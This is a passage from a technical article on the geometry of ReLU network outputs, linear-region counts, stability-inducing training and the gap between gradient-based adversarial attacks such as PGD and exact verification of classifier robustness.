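| 0 to 1 | (t, 0) | bottom, left to right |
| 1 to 2 | (1, t − 1) | right, upwards |
| 2 to 3 | (3 − t, 1) | top, right to left |
| 3 to 4 | (0, 4 − t) | left, downwards |

The coefficients are the changes in slope at each corner. For example, the slope of p is 1 on the first side, then 0, −1 and 0, so it changes by 1, −1, −1 and 1 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same method traces any path of m straight segments with m neurons.

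The reachable set is the outline of the square, and its convex hull is the full square. The centre (0.5, 0.5) belongs to the hull, but no input produces it.

The hole appears only at the output. The first hidden neuron always equals t, so the path through the hidden space never returns to an earlier point. That path runs from (0, 0, 0, 0) at t = 0 to (4, 3, 2, 1) at t = 4, and the output map closes the loop by sending both ends to (0, 0). If t stopped at 3.9, the output path would end at (0, 0.1) and leave a gap. If a second hidden layer takes p and q as its pre-activations, its ReLU changes nothing because neither is ever negative, so that hidden layer also contains the hole.

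The outline has no area, but a reachable set with area can also have a hole. We can add two inputs s₁ and s₂, take the ball of radius 2 around (2, 0, 0), and let the outputs be p + 0.05s₁ and q + 0.05s₂. Two more hidden neurons can carry the new inputs, for instance as ReLU(s₁ + 2) and ReLU(s₂ + 2), because the output map can subtract the constants. Each point of the outline spreads into a square with sides of 0.2. The reachable set becomes a square frame of area 0.8 around an open square with sides of 0.8 that the network cannot reach. The frame's convex hull has area 1.44.

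Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof by Arora and colleagues that a ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise linear function. Combining one such network per output in parallel gives a ReLU network for any continuous piecewise linear map with several outputs. The reachable sets over L-infinity balls are therefore exactly the images of boxes under such maps.

### Overlap and loss of dimension

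Each linear region in the ball maps to one polytope in the output space, but an exact description may need fewer polytopes than there are regions, because the images of different regions can coincide. For example, a network with 40 neurons can apply the ten-fold tent map to each coordinate of the square [0, 1]² and output (T¹⁰(x₁), T¹⁰(x₂)). It divides the square into 1,024² = 1,048,576 regions and maps each one onto the whole square, so the reachable set is a single convex polytope. This does not happen with the zigzag because its first output, x, keeps the images of different regions apart.

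The images of two regions can also overlap in part, or one can contain the other. Containment occurs in the max network of the first section, where one region produces the outputs from 1 to 3 and the other only those from 1 to 2.5. The number of linear regions is therefore an upper bound on the number of convex pieces needed, which can be far smaller.

A region's image can also have a lower dimension than the region. With two hidden layers, the linear part of the network on a region is the matrix W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. If the region has interior points, the dimension of its image equals the rank of this matrix. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (2024) sorts inputs by the rank of the corresponding product up to a chosen layer. The rank of a product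 never exceeds the rank of any factor, so if only 10 neurons of some layer are on, a region of a 784-dimensional ball has an image of dimension at most 10 from that layer onwards. If a whole layer is off, the image is a single point. In the two-neuron layer of the previous section, this happens to 9/24 of the box, and no later layer can separate those inputs again.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes changes in the topology of a data set, such as new holes, to the rank of the maps and to overlaps, where different parts of the data intersect in the output. When every activation region meets the data in a convex set, as it does for a ball, only the overlaps matter, so loss of dimension alone cannot create a hole. In the square outline, the overlap that creates the hole is the single point (0, 0), which the network produces at both t = 0 and t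 = 4.

Later layers cannot restore a lost dimension, but folding can make a thin set hard to tell from a thick one. Each segment of the zigzag rises or falls between heights 0 and 1 over a horizontal distance of 2⁻ᵏ, so every point of the unit square lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the zigzag. Bailey and Telgarsky use such curves to approximate a uniform distribution over a square or higher-dimensional cube using a network with only one random input. The zigzag has zero area, but for k = 10 its convex hull covers 99.9% of the square.

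## How many linear pieces one ball contains

An exact description of the reachable set needs at most one polytope for each linear region that meets the ball. A network's width, depth and input dimension limit how many regions exist, and the radius limits how many of them the ball can meet.

### Limits from width, depth and dimension

Each of the n neurons in a single hidden layer switches on or off across a hyperplane in the input space. When d = 2, these hyperplanes are lines, and we can count the regions they form by adding the lines one at a time. If a new line crosses k earlier lines at k separate points, those points divide it into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The plane starts as one region, the first line adds one more, the second adds at most two, and so on, so n lines form at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which is 5,051 for n = 100.

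In d dimensions, the maximum number of regions that have volume is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. Hanin and Rolnick note that hyperplanes in general position, such as randomly chosen ones, always produce exactly this many regions. When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!. When d is at least n, it equals 2^n, so 100 neurons with 100 or more inputs can divide the space into 2^100 regions (about 10^30), one for each activation pattern.

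Further layers multiply these numbers. Inside one region of the first layer, the second-layer neurons switch along flat hyperplanes, so they split that region into at most the number of parts given by the formula. Repeating this argument for L layers bounds the total number of regions by the L-th power of the sum. For fixed d and L, this is O(n^(Ld)), the bound that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* states with the output layer included in the count. With d = 2, three layers of 100 neurons could have up to 5,051³, or about 130 billion, regions, while a single layer of 300 neurons has at most 45,151. The tent-map network shows that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

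### Only unstable neurons cut the ball

Each stable neuron is either active throughout the ball or inactive throughout it, so activation patterns within the ball can differ only in the unstable neurons. If u neurons are unstable, at most 2^u patterns occur, however large the rest of the network is. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of regions with nonzero volume is also at most C(u, 0) + … + C(u, d). This bound is smaller than 2^u only when u exceeds d, so it rarely helps with images, where the input dimension d is in the hundreds or thousands.

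The number u never decreases as ε grows, because a larger ball around the same centre contains all the inputs of the smaller one, so unstable neurons in every layer stay unstable. The stability formula from the two-neuron example gives the radius at which each first-layer neuron becomes unstable. In the max network around (2, 1.5), this radius is 0.25 for the first neuron and 1.5 for the other two, so u jumps from 0 to 1 and then to 3. Deeper layers have no such formula.

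Fewer than 2^u patterns may occur. At ε = 1.75, all three neurons of the max network are unstable, which would allow eight patterns, but only three patterns occur on a region with nonzero area. One reason is that the second and third neurons switch along the same line.

### Region counts in random and trained networks

A cube is an L-infinity ball, and Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average number of regions in a cube when the weights and biases are random. For a network with N neurons in total, where N is at least d, the bound for a ball of radius ε is

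(2εTN)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on how large the neurons' gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster. The exponent does not include depth, unlike the exponent in the worst-case bound of n^(Ld).

As with their doubts about folding, the reason is that a neuron's pre-activation is unlikely to cross zero many times unless the gradients are steep. Along a line, each neuron therefore contributes only a few boundaries per unit of length, whatever layer it is in.

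The theorem may not apply to the small balls considered in robustness problems, because it assumes that the side of the cube exceeds a certain constant. The bound is also weak when the network has no more neurons than inputs, because it is then 2^N per unit of volume.

Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST, a data set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The averages stayed close to the theory's prediction of about one region per neuron, or 96, even when some of the labels were random. They also trained the same architecture to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. These networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training increased this by no more than a small constant factor, whereas the worst-case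 bound for this architecture in the plane is 148 million.

More recent counts in higher dimensions agree with this. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of synthetic data and enumerated every region. Their program starts in one region, uses linear programs to find which neurons' boundaries form its faces, crosses each face into a neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new regions. The table compares their average counts for layers of 16 neurons with the formula for a single layer containing the same total number of neurons.

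| Hidden layers | Measured, d = 4 | Single-layer formula, d = 4 | Measured, d = 5 | Single-layer formula, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1,780,000 | 1,925,357 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 |

Most of the deep networks have region counts within about 11% of the formula, but the four-layer networks with five inputs fall well below it. The worst-case bound for four layers and d = 4 is 2,517⁴, or about 4 × 10^13. In these networks, the number of regions depends mainly on the number of neurons and the input dimension, and extra layers have little effect beyond the neurons they add.

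As the input dimension grows, the regions soon become too numerous to enumerate. Gaines and Bi also trained a network with 128 neurons on California house prices, where each input has eight numbers, and stopped the enumeration after 8 million regions. The single-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion for such a network. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, they analysed only the last few layers instead of attempting the full input space. They treated these layers as functions of a hidden representation with five coordinates for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10.

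All of these counts cover a whole line, plane or input space. A small ball meets only some of the regions, but a ball around an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a count over a plane is of little use for estimating how many regions the ball meets. For such balls, researchers usually report the number of unstable neurons instead.

### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face.

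If n lines in the plane are in general position, the other lines cut each line into n pieces, so there are n² pieces. Each piece separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is 2n² divided by the number of regions. For n = 100 that is 20,000/5,051, or about 3.96, just under 2d = 4. Gaines and Bi extend the result to any dimension and depth by removing neurons one at a time, starting with the last layer, and tracking how many regions and faces disappear.

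For a 28 by 28 image, a region has at most 1,568 neighbours on average. In a network with 10,000 neurons, 10,000 inequalities describe each region, so on average at least 84% of them are redundant. However, in the experiments on house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, regions that contain training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. Since robustness studies usually centre their balls on data points, the region at the centre may have more faces than the average suggests.

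Second, any two regions are at most (m + 1)^L steps apart, where each step crosses one face and m is the width of the widest layer. This bound does not depend on d, even though the number of regions grows exponentially with d.

In a network with m neurons per layer, a straight segment between two inputs crosses the hyperplane of each first-layer neuron at most once, so the first layer cuts the segment into at most m + 1 linear pieces. The first layer is linear on each piece, so each second-layer neuron switches at most once there, which leaves at most (m + 1)² pieces. Each further layer multiplies this bound by m + 1. The same argument applies to two inputs in a ball, because the ball contains the whole segment between them.

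Actual distances seem to be far shorter than the bound. For four layers of 16 neurons, the bound is 83,521 steps, but Gaines and Bi estimate the largest distance at about 76 steps with four inputs and 71 with five. These estimates are rough because each is the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. For one layer of 16 neurons, the estimate was 22.5, but the largest distance is exactly 16 because some pair of regions differs in the state of every neuron. Short paths also do little to help find a particular region, because there are many neighbours to choose from at each step.

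### Counting the regions is itself hard

The single-layer formula gives the exact count only when the hyperplanes are in general position. A network's weights can violate this condition, and then even one hidden layer is hard to analyse.

For example, the network

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

has three neurons and three inputs. Three planes in general position would create eight regions. Here there are only six, one for each way of ordering the three inputs by size, because the other two patterns contradict themselves. If the first two neurons are on, then x₁ > x₂ > x₃, so the third must be on too.

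More generally, any graph defines a network with one neuron ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) for each edge between nodes i and j. The number of regions equals the number of ways to give every edge a direction without creating a cycle. Counting these is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Stargalla and colleagues use this to prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six of their definitions of a region.

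Counting only the regions that meet a ball is no easier than counting them all. In these networks every neuron's hyperplane passes through the origin, so every region touches the origin and meets every ball centered there. The count for such a ball is therefore the same as for the whole space.

Stargalla and colleagues also study the much simpler question of whether a network's function has more than one affine piece. For one hidden layer, an algorithm answers this quickly by grouping the neurons that share a hyperplane and checking whether their kinks cancel. With two hidden layers, the question is NP-hard. The proof translates a logical formula with d true-or-false variables into a network with d inputs. The network outputs a positive number near each corner of the unit cube that satisfies the formula and zero everywhere else, so its function has more than one piece exactly when some corner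 satisfies the formula.

Even estimating the number of affine pieces to within a factor of 2^d is NP-hard for networks with three or more hidden layers. It is not known whether the number can be approximated well for networks with one hidden layer.

A program can count activation patterns with modest memory by testing each of the 2^(Ln) lists of neuron states with linear programs and keeping only a running total, but this takes exponential time. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks may allow faster methods because they seem to have fewer regions, but they also construct networks with relatively few regions where counting them can still be hard.

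### Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

Since u depends on the weights, training can reduce it. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how this affects an exact solver. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 4,804 ReLUs in all. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by gradient search, and then added one change after another. These are the results for ε = 0.1:

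| Training | Unstable neurons (average) | Solving time per image | Images proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.0% | 99.17% |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.2% | 99.00% |
| + removal of very small weights | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.1% | 98.99% |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.6% | 98.94% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.3% | 98.68% |

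The first row is not fully comparable with the others, because it covers only 100 images, with a solver time limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of two minutes per image.

Solving time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons, u. Removing small weights halved the time while u barely changed, because the solver's linear programs contained fewer variables. The solver also does not go through all 2^u patterns. With u = 101 there could be 2.5 × 10^30 of them, yet it finished in half a second on average.

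The stability penalty in the last row uses a lower bound l and an upper bound h on each neuron's pre-activation over the ball. A neuron is certainly stable if l and h have the same sign, but the sign is a step function and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Xiao and colleagues therefore add the smooth function

−tanh(1 + l·h)

to the training loss for each neuron. It is about −1 for a neuron that is clearly stable, such as one with l = 1 and h = 2, and rises towards 1 as the range extends further on both sides of zero.

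The bounds are computed with interval arithmetic because it is fast enough to run at every training step. It calculates each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer, as if the neurons in that layer varied independently. The resulting bounds are exact in the first layer and get looser with depth. In the network with 278 unstable neurons, the third layer had 32 unstable neurons according to the solver's tighter bounds, but 70 according to simple interval arithmetic. The penalty therefore also acts on some neurons that are already stable.

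The penalty reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, it made solving 4 to 13 times faster at radii from 0.1 to 0.3 and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it cut the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and the solving time from 83 to 22 seconds, but accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

The penalty raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the solver could prove robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but it may have made the network less robust while making its robustness easier to prove. Without the penalty, the solver ran out of time on many images, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.1% to 31.3%, an upper bound found with a gradient attack. With the penalty, the true share is between 20.3% and 22.7%.

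In these experiments, networks trained for larger balls also did not always have more unstable neurons. Before Xiao and colleagues added the stability penalty, their MNIST networks had 278 unstable neurons at ε = 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3. They trained a separate network for each radius, and u would still grow with the radius within any one network.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) combines a similar penalty with grafting, which replaces selected ReLUs with affine functions. These have no kink, so they create no new regions. For the remaining unstable neurons, the penalty is 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s = h/(h − l) is the fraction of the neuron's range that lies above zero. The penalty increases with s, so it pushes unstable neurons towards staying off.

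Certified training reduces u indirectly. It minimises an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball, rather than the loss at particular perturbed inputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes this bound with interval arithmetic. A network gets a low loss only if the intervals stay narrow, and narrow intervals are less likely to contain zero.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that compares such methods, uses the share of unstable neurons to measure how fragmented the loss is over the ball. Adversarial training reduced this share considerably compared with standard training, and certified training reduced it further. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, an adversarial method.

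The benchmark counts a neuron as unstable if it changes state among sampled inputs, so it can miss unstable neurons but never counts a stable one. Interval bounds can overcount but never miss an unstable neuron. The two counts nearly agreed for the networks with certified training, so incomplete sampling alone does not explain the low figures.

The set of unstable neurons also changes from one input region to another. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether a verifier can reuse one proof for several regions, which works best if the same neurons are unstable in all of them. It compares six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 images per network. In most cases, the share of first-layer neurons that were stable in every region of a group fell quickly as the group grew, though the training method had a large effect. A proof that covers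 many regions has to handle every neuron that is unstable in any of them, even if each region has only a few.

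## Why non-convexity matters for the worst case, and where gradient search gets stuck

The margin is a linear function of the outputs, so it has the same minimum over the reachable set f(B) as over the convex hull of f(B). The worst margin therefore depends only on the hull, and the non-convex shape of f(B) does not explain why the worst margin is hard to find.

### The hull argument

The margin a·y of an output vector y has the same minimum over f(B) as over the convex hull of f(B). Let m be the minimum over f(B). Every point q of the hull is a weighted average of points of f(B), with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Since a·y is linear, a·q is the same weighted average of the margins at those points. Each of those margins is at least m, so a·q is too. The hull also contains f(B), so its minimum cannot be higher than m. The same argument works for maxima.

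In the two-neuron layer of Mao and colleagues, the maximum of u₁ + u₂ is 2 over both the set of reachable outputs and its much larger convex hull. Every point of the hull on the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) attains this maximum, including (1, 1), which no input produces. A point that maximizes a linear function over the hull need not be an output, but some output always attains the same maximum.

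The argument applies only to the last layer, because earlier layers are followed by more ReLUs, which are not linear. Suppose the layer after the two neurons computes min(u₁, u₂), which equals u₁ − ReLU(u₁ − u₂). Its maximum is 0.5 over the image but 1 over the convex hull, at the unreachable point (1, 1).

Some questions about the final outputs also depend on the exact shape of f(B). One example is whether the network that traces the outline of a square can produce an output within 0.1 of the centre. It can't, but the convex hull of its outputs contains the centre, so using the hull would give the wrong answer.

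These questions don't arise in classification. With K classes, robustness as defined in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) requires every output to lie in an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, one for each rival class. This intersection is convex, so it contains f(B) exactly when it contains the convex hull of f(B). Robustness therefore depends only on the K − 1 worst margins, however many pieces f(B) has. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format with the same structure, in which a robustness query over a box lists alternatives, one for each other class that could win.

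A verifier can often skip some of these minimisations. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) discard a class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score. This removed an average of 6.57 of the ten labels for one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, and none for another.

### Where the difficulty lies

If we had a short list of linear inequalities describing the convex hull, a linear program could find the worst margin quickly. But the worst-case problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can produce such a list for every network unless P = NP.

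A reachable set can have a short description that is still hard to compute. Suppose we add the margin to the network as its last affine map. The reachable set is then an interval, which is convex and takes only two numbers to describe. But one of those numbers is the worst margin, so finding the description means solving the original problem.

One can also search the inputs directly, since the ball is a simple set and computing the margin at one input takes a single pass through the network. But for ReLU networks, the margin is generally neither a convex nor a concave function of the input x. The ReLU of an affine function is convex, but a network adds such functions with positive and negative weights, and a negative weight makes a convex function concave. If the margin were convex, every local minimum would be global, and a program could find one by moving downhill. If it were concave, some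 corner of the ball would attain the minimum.

The examples below are easier to follow as maximisation problems. If the correct class has a constant score and a rival class has score g(x), the margin is worst where g is largest.

### Corners, edges and interior points

On the interval [−1, 1], the function |x|, which two ReLUs can compute, reaches its maximum of 1 at both corners. The function 1 − |x| uses the same two neurons, but it reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0 and equals 0 at both corners, so a program that checked only the corners would miss the maximum. In two dimensions, |x₁| − |x₂| is 0 at all four corners of [−1, 1]² and reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the midpoints of two edges.

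*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a condition under which some corner is always optimal, namely that the function is convex in each coordinate when the others are fixed. A convex function on an interval is highest at an endpoint, so from any input, moving each coordinate in turn to the better end of its range never lowers the function and ends at a corner. Networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights meet this condition, but there are still 2^d corners to choose from.

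For other networks, the candidates are the corners of the linear regions within the ball. The network is affine on each region, and an affine function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner. The point x = 0 in the second example is such a corner, because both neurons switch there. Soltanalian applies this to networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Each candidate is a point where three planes meet, chosen from the 32 planes on which neurons switch and the six faces of the box. These 38 planes give 8,436 combinations of three, few enough to check them all. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

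### A four-variable trap

Even when some corner is optimal, a local search can end at the wrong one. Consider

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + 2|x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + 2|x₄ − x₁|

on [0, 1]⁴, the ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so one hidden layer of eight neurons computes g. Soltanalian uses sums of this kind, without the weights of 2, to encode the graph problem MaxCut.

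The global maximum is 6. No absolute value can exceed 1 on this box, so g is at most 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) reaches this bound because neighbouring coordinates all differ by 1.

The input (1, 1, 0, 0) gives only 4, but it is a strict local maximum. Any other input in the box has the form

(1 − a, 1 − b, c, d),

where a, b, c and d are non-negative and not all zero. If none of them exceeds 1/2, then

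g = |a − b| + 2(1 − b − c) + |c − d| + 2(1 − a − d)
 = 4 − 2(a + b + c + d) + |a − b| + |c − d|.

Since |a − b| is at most a + b and |c − d| is at most c + d, this gives

g ≤ 4 − (a + b + c + d) < 4.

Every change of up to half the width of the box therefore makes g smaller. Moving any one of the four coordinates all the way to its other limit also lowers g, from 4 to 3. On the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0), g falls from 4 to 3 at the midpoint, then rises to 6.

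If the correct class has a constant score of 5, the margin at (1, 1, 0, 0) is 1, while the worst margin is −1. A search that stops at the local maximum finds no misclassified input, although the ball contains one.

The function g is convex, and so is its reachable set, the interval from 0 to 6. Gradient search can still get stuck because we are maximising g, which is the same as minimising the concave function −g.

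### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the ball for an input with a low margin. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as an attack that changes the input step by step to increase a chosen loss. To lower the margin, PGD takes the following steps.

1. Pick a random input x in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to x.
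3. Move each coordinate by a fixed amount α, down if its entry in the gradient is positive and up if it is negative.
4. Clip each coordinate back to within ε of its value at the centre c.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and keep the input with the lowest margin.

A random restart repeats the whole procedure from a new starting point.

Using only the signs of the gradient makes sense because the signs of an affine function's coefficients determine where on a box it is lowest. If every neuron is stable over the ball, the margin is one affine function, and a single step of size ε from the centre, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), reaches its exact minimum. With unstable neurons, the gradient describes only the linear region that contains the current input, so the other regions don't affect PGD's steps until it enters them.

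In the four-variable trap, PGD steps up the gradient to maximise g, and the starting point determines where it ends up. If it starts with x₁ > x₄ and x₂ > x₃, the two terms with weight 2 push x₁ and x₂ up and x₃ and x₄ down, and the terms with weight 1 are too weak to reverse these directions. Each step widens the gaps between x₁ and x₄ and between x₂ and x₃ until clipping stops it, so the search always ends at (1, 1, 0, 0), where g is 4. These starting points fill a quarter of the box. By the same reasoning, another quarter leads to (0, 0, 1, 1), where g is also 4, and the remaining half leads to (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), where g is 6.

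A single random start therefore succeeds with probability 1/2, and ten independent starts all fail with probability about 0.001. But adding up 30 copies of g, each with its own four inputs, gives a larger network with 120 inputs and 240 ReLUs. PGD treats the copies independently, so it reaches the global maximum only if all 30 starting blocks are good ones. The probability of this is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, so even a million restarts would probably fail. This network is not hard to analyse once you notice that the copies do not interact and can be solved one at a time, but it shows that the number of restarts needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

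Random starts also avoid a problem at the centre of the box, where all eight pre-activations of g are zero. Most software takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero, so the gradient vanishes and a search from the centre never moves, even though g is at its minimum there.

PGD can also get stuck at points that are not strict local maxima. Suppose we use it to maximise u₁ + u₂ in the two-neuron layer. Both neurons are off on 9/24 of the input box, so a search that starts there has zero gradient and the sum stays at 0. Both neurons are on in 1/24 of the box, where u₁ + u₂ equals −2x₁ − 1. A search that starts there moves straight to the left side of the box and stops on a stretch of that side where the sum is constant at 1. Only the remaining 14/24 of starting points lead to the maximum of 2.

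When the best input lies in the interior, a search with a fixed step size can keep jumping back and forth over it. For 1 − |x| with α = 0.3, a search that starts at 0.1 jumps to −0.2, then back to 0.1, and repeats this forever. The best value it finds is 0.9 instead of 1. Auto-PGD, a later variant, adapts the step size and adds momentum. Its developers claimed that it was stronger because it avoided such cycles. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. Plain PGD remains common in robustness tests.

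### A bound from one side

Every input that PGD tries lies in the ball, so the lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on the worst margin. If this bound is negative, the network is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the input PGD found. If the bound is positive, the worst margin could still be negative.

More restarts can lower the bound but cannot turn it into a proof. If each start succeeds with probability p, then r independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. With p = 0.0001, a thousand restarts all fail about 90% of the time, and in practice p is unknown.

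The same holds when the radius is the quantity being sought. The distance to a misclassified input is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, and *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that attacks cannot prove such bounds tight. Proving robustness requires a lower bound on the worst-case margin, which has to come from a convex relaxation or a complete verifier.

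The rules of the verification competition reflect this asymmetry. When one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the organisers accept the violation only if the second tool supplies an input that breaks the property. They run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reports. There is no comparably simple check for the claim that no such input exists.

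Relying on attacks alone has misled researchers before. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, were soon shown to be vulnerable to attack.

### Measured gaps between attacks and exact optima

On small networks, exact solvers can find the true optimum, so we can measure how far an attack's result is from it. Carlini and colleagues did this for the smallest change to an image that makes a network assign it a chosen wrong class. Their MNIST network had 24 neurons per hidden layer and fewer than 100 in total. They took ten images, targeted each of the nine wrong classes for every image, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to make the change small and the classification wrong at the same time. A complete verifier then searched for a smaller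 change, to a precision of 0.001.

In the L-infinity norm, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In these, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with an average improvement per case of 11.6%. For a second network, trained adversarially, the verifier finished 81 cases. The averages there were 0.211 and 0.193, and the average improvement was also 11.6%. The gaps in the unfinished cases may well have been larger or smaller, so the 38 cases are weaker evidence about the first network than the 81 are about the second.

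Carlini and colleagues took these results as evidence that iterative attacks come close to the optimum. Individual cases varied widely around the average, though, and in many the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest misclassified input and settled in a worse local minimum. A small step towards the true optimum before the descent fixed this, but random steps did not help much.

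The gaps hardly affected the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both, adversarial training raised the true average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

Tjeng and colleagues fixed the radius and counted the test images whose ball contains a misclassified input, including images that the network already misclassifies. Their solver settled every test image for the five MNIST networks below. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding those the network already misclassifies.

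| Network | ε | Wrong at the centre | Found by PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
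| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The four convolutional networks have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but each was trained for its own radius. So the table does not show how PGD's success on a fixed network would change as the ball grows.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a network with 107,496 ReLUs misclassified 72.93% of the images at the centre of the ball. PGD raised the error to 76.52%, but the true worst-case error is between 77.29% and 77.60%. PGD therefore missed between 18% and 23% of the images that the network classifies correctly at the centre but misclassifies elsewhere in the ball.

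Most misses occurred when the nearest misclassified input was almost ε away from the centre. Tjeng and colleagues explain this with basins of attraction, the regions from which gradient descent leads to a misclassified input. A single random start succeeds only if it lands in one of these basins, which probably fill little of the ball when misclassified inputs exist only near its edge. They used one random start per image, so restarts would presumably have found some of the missed inputs. They also warn that someone could train a network to look robust under PGD by placing many misclassified inputs just inside the radius.

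This pattern fits the distances that Carlini and colleagues measured, although the attacks differ. Suppose an attack finds misclassified inputs 12% further away than the nearest one. At a radius of 0.1, it succeeds when the nearest misclassified input is 0.05 away but fails when it is 0.095 away. A modest average gap can therefore make an attack fail on many images if their nearest misclassified inputs lie just inside the radius.

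*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* addresses the worst-case problem directly by comparing the values that attacks find for a linear function of the outputs with its exact maximum. The test networks include 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and three networks with 32 to 128 ReLUs that estimate an aircraft's position from a 16-by-8-pixel image. For the image networks, the radius ranged from 0.016 to 0.08. The attacks often came close to the true maximum, but some gaps were substantial. L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates curvature from past gradients, came closest. Its median time per problem was 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.19 for PGD and 0.13 for FGSM. The comparison includes only problems that an exact solver could finish, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

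*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports much tighter upper bounds than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, over radii spanning up to three orders of magnitude. The method represents each unstable neuron with two non-negative variables, p and q. The pre-activation is p − q, the neuron's output is p, and the constraint pq = 0 forces at least one of the two to be zero. This describes the ReLU exactly, so any solution corresponds to a real input and its true margin. For numerical reasons, the solver allows pq to be as large as about 10⁻⁵, which changes the bound by less than 10⁻⁵.

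The solver is still local and can stop at a poor optimum, as PGD does. Li and colleagues therefore pair it with a method that computes lower bounds on the worst margin, and they split the problem into cases until these bounds nearly meet the upper bound from the solver. The upper bound alone settles whether the network is robust only when it is negative. The gap between the two bounds also shows how far the best input found can be from the true worst case.

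## Why finding the exact worst case is NP-hard

Restarts and better step sizes improve gradient search, but no fast method finds the worst margin for every ReLU network and every ball unless P = NP. The proof turns a well-known NP-hard graph problem into a question about the worst margin of a network with one hidden layer.

### From cuts to margins

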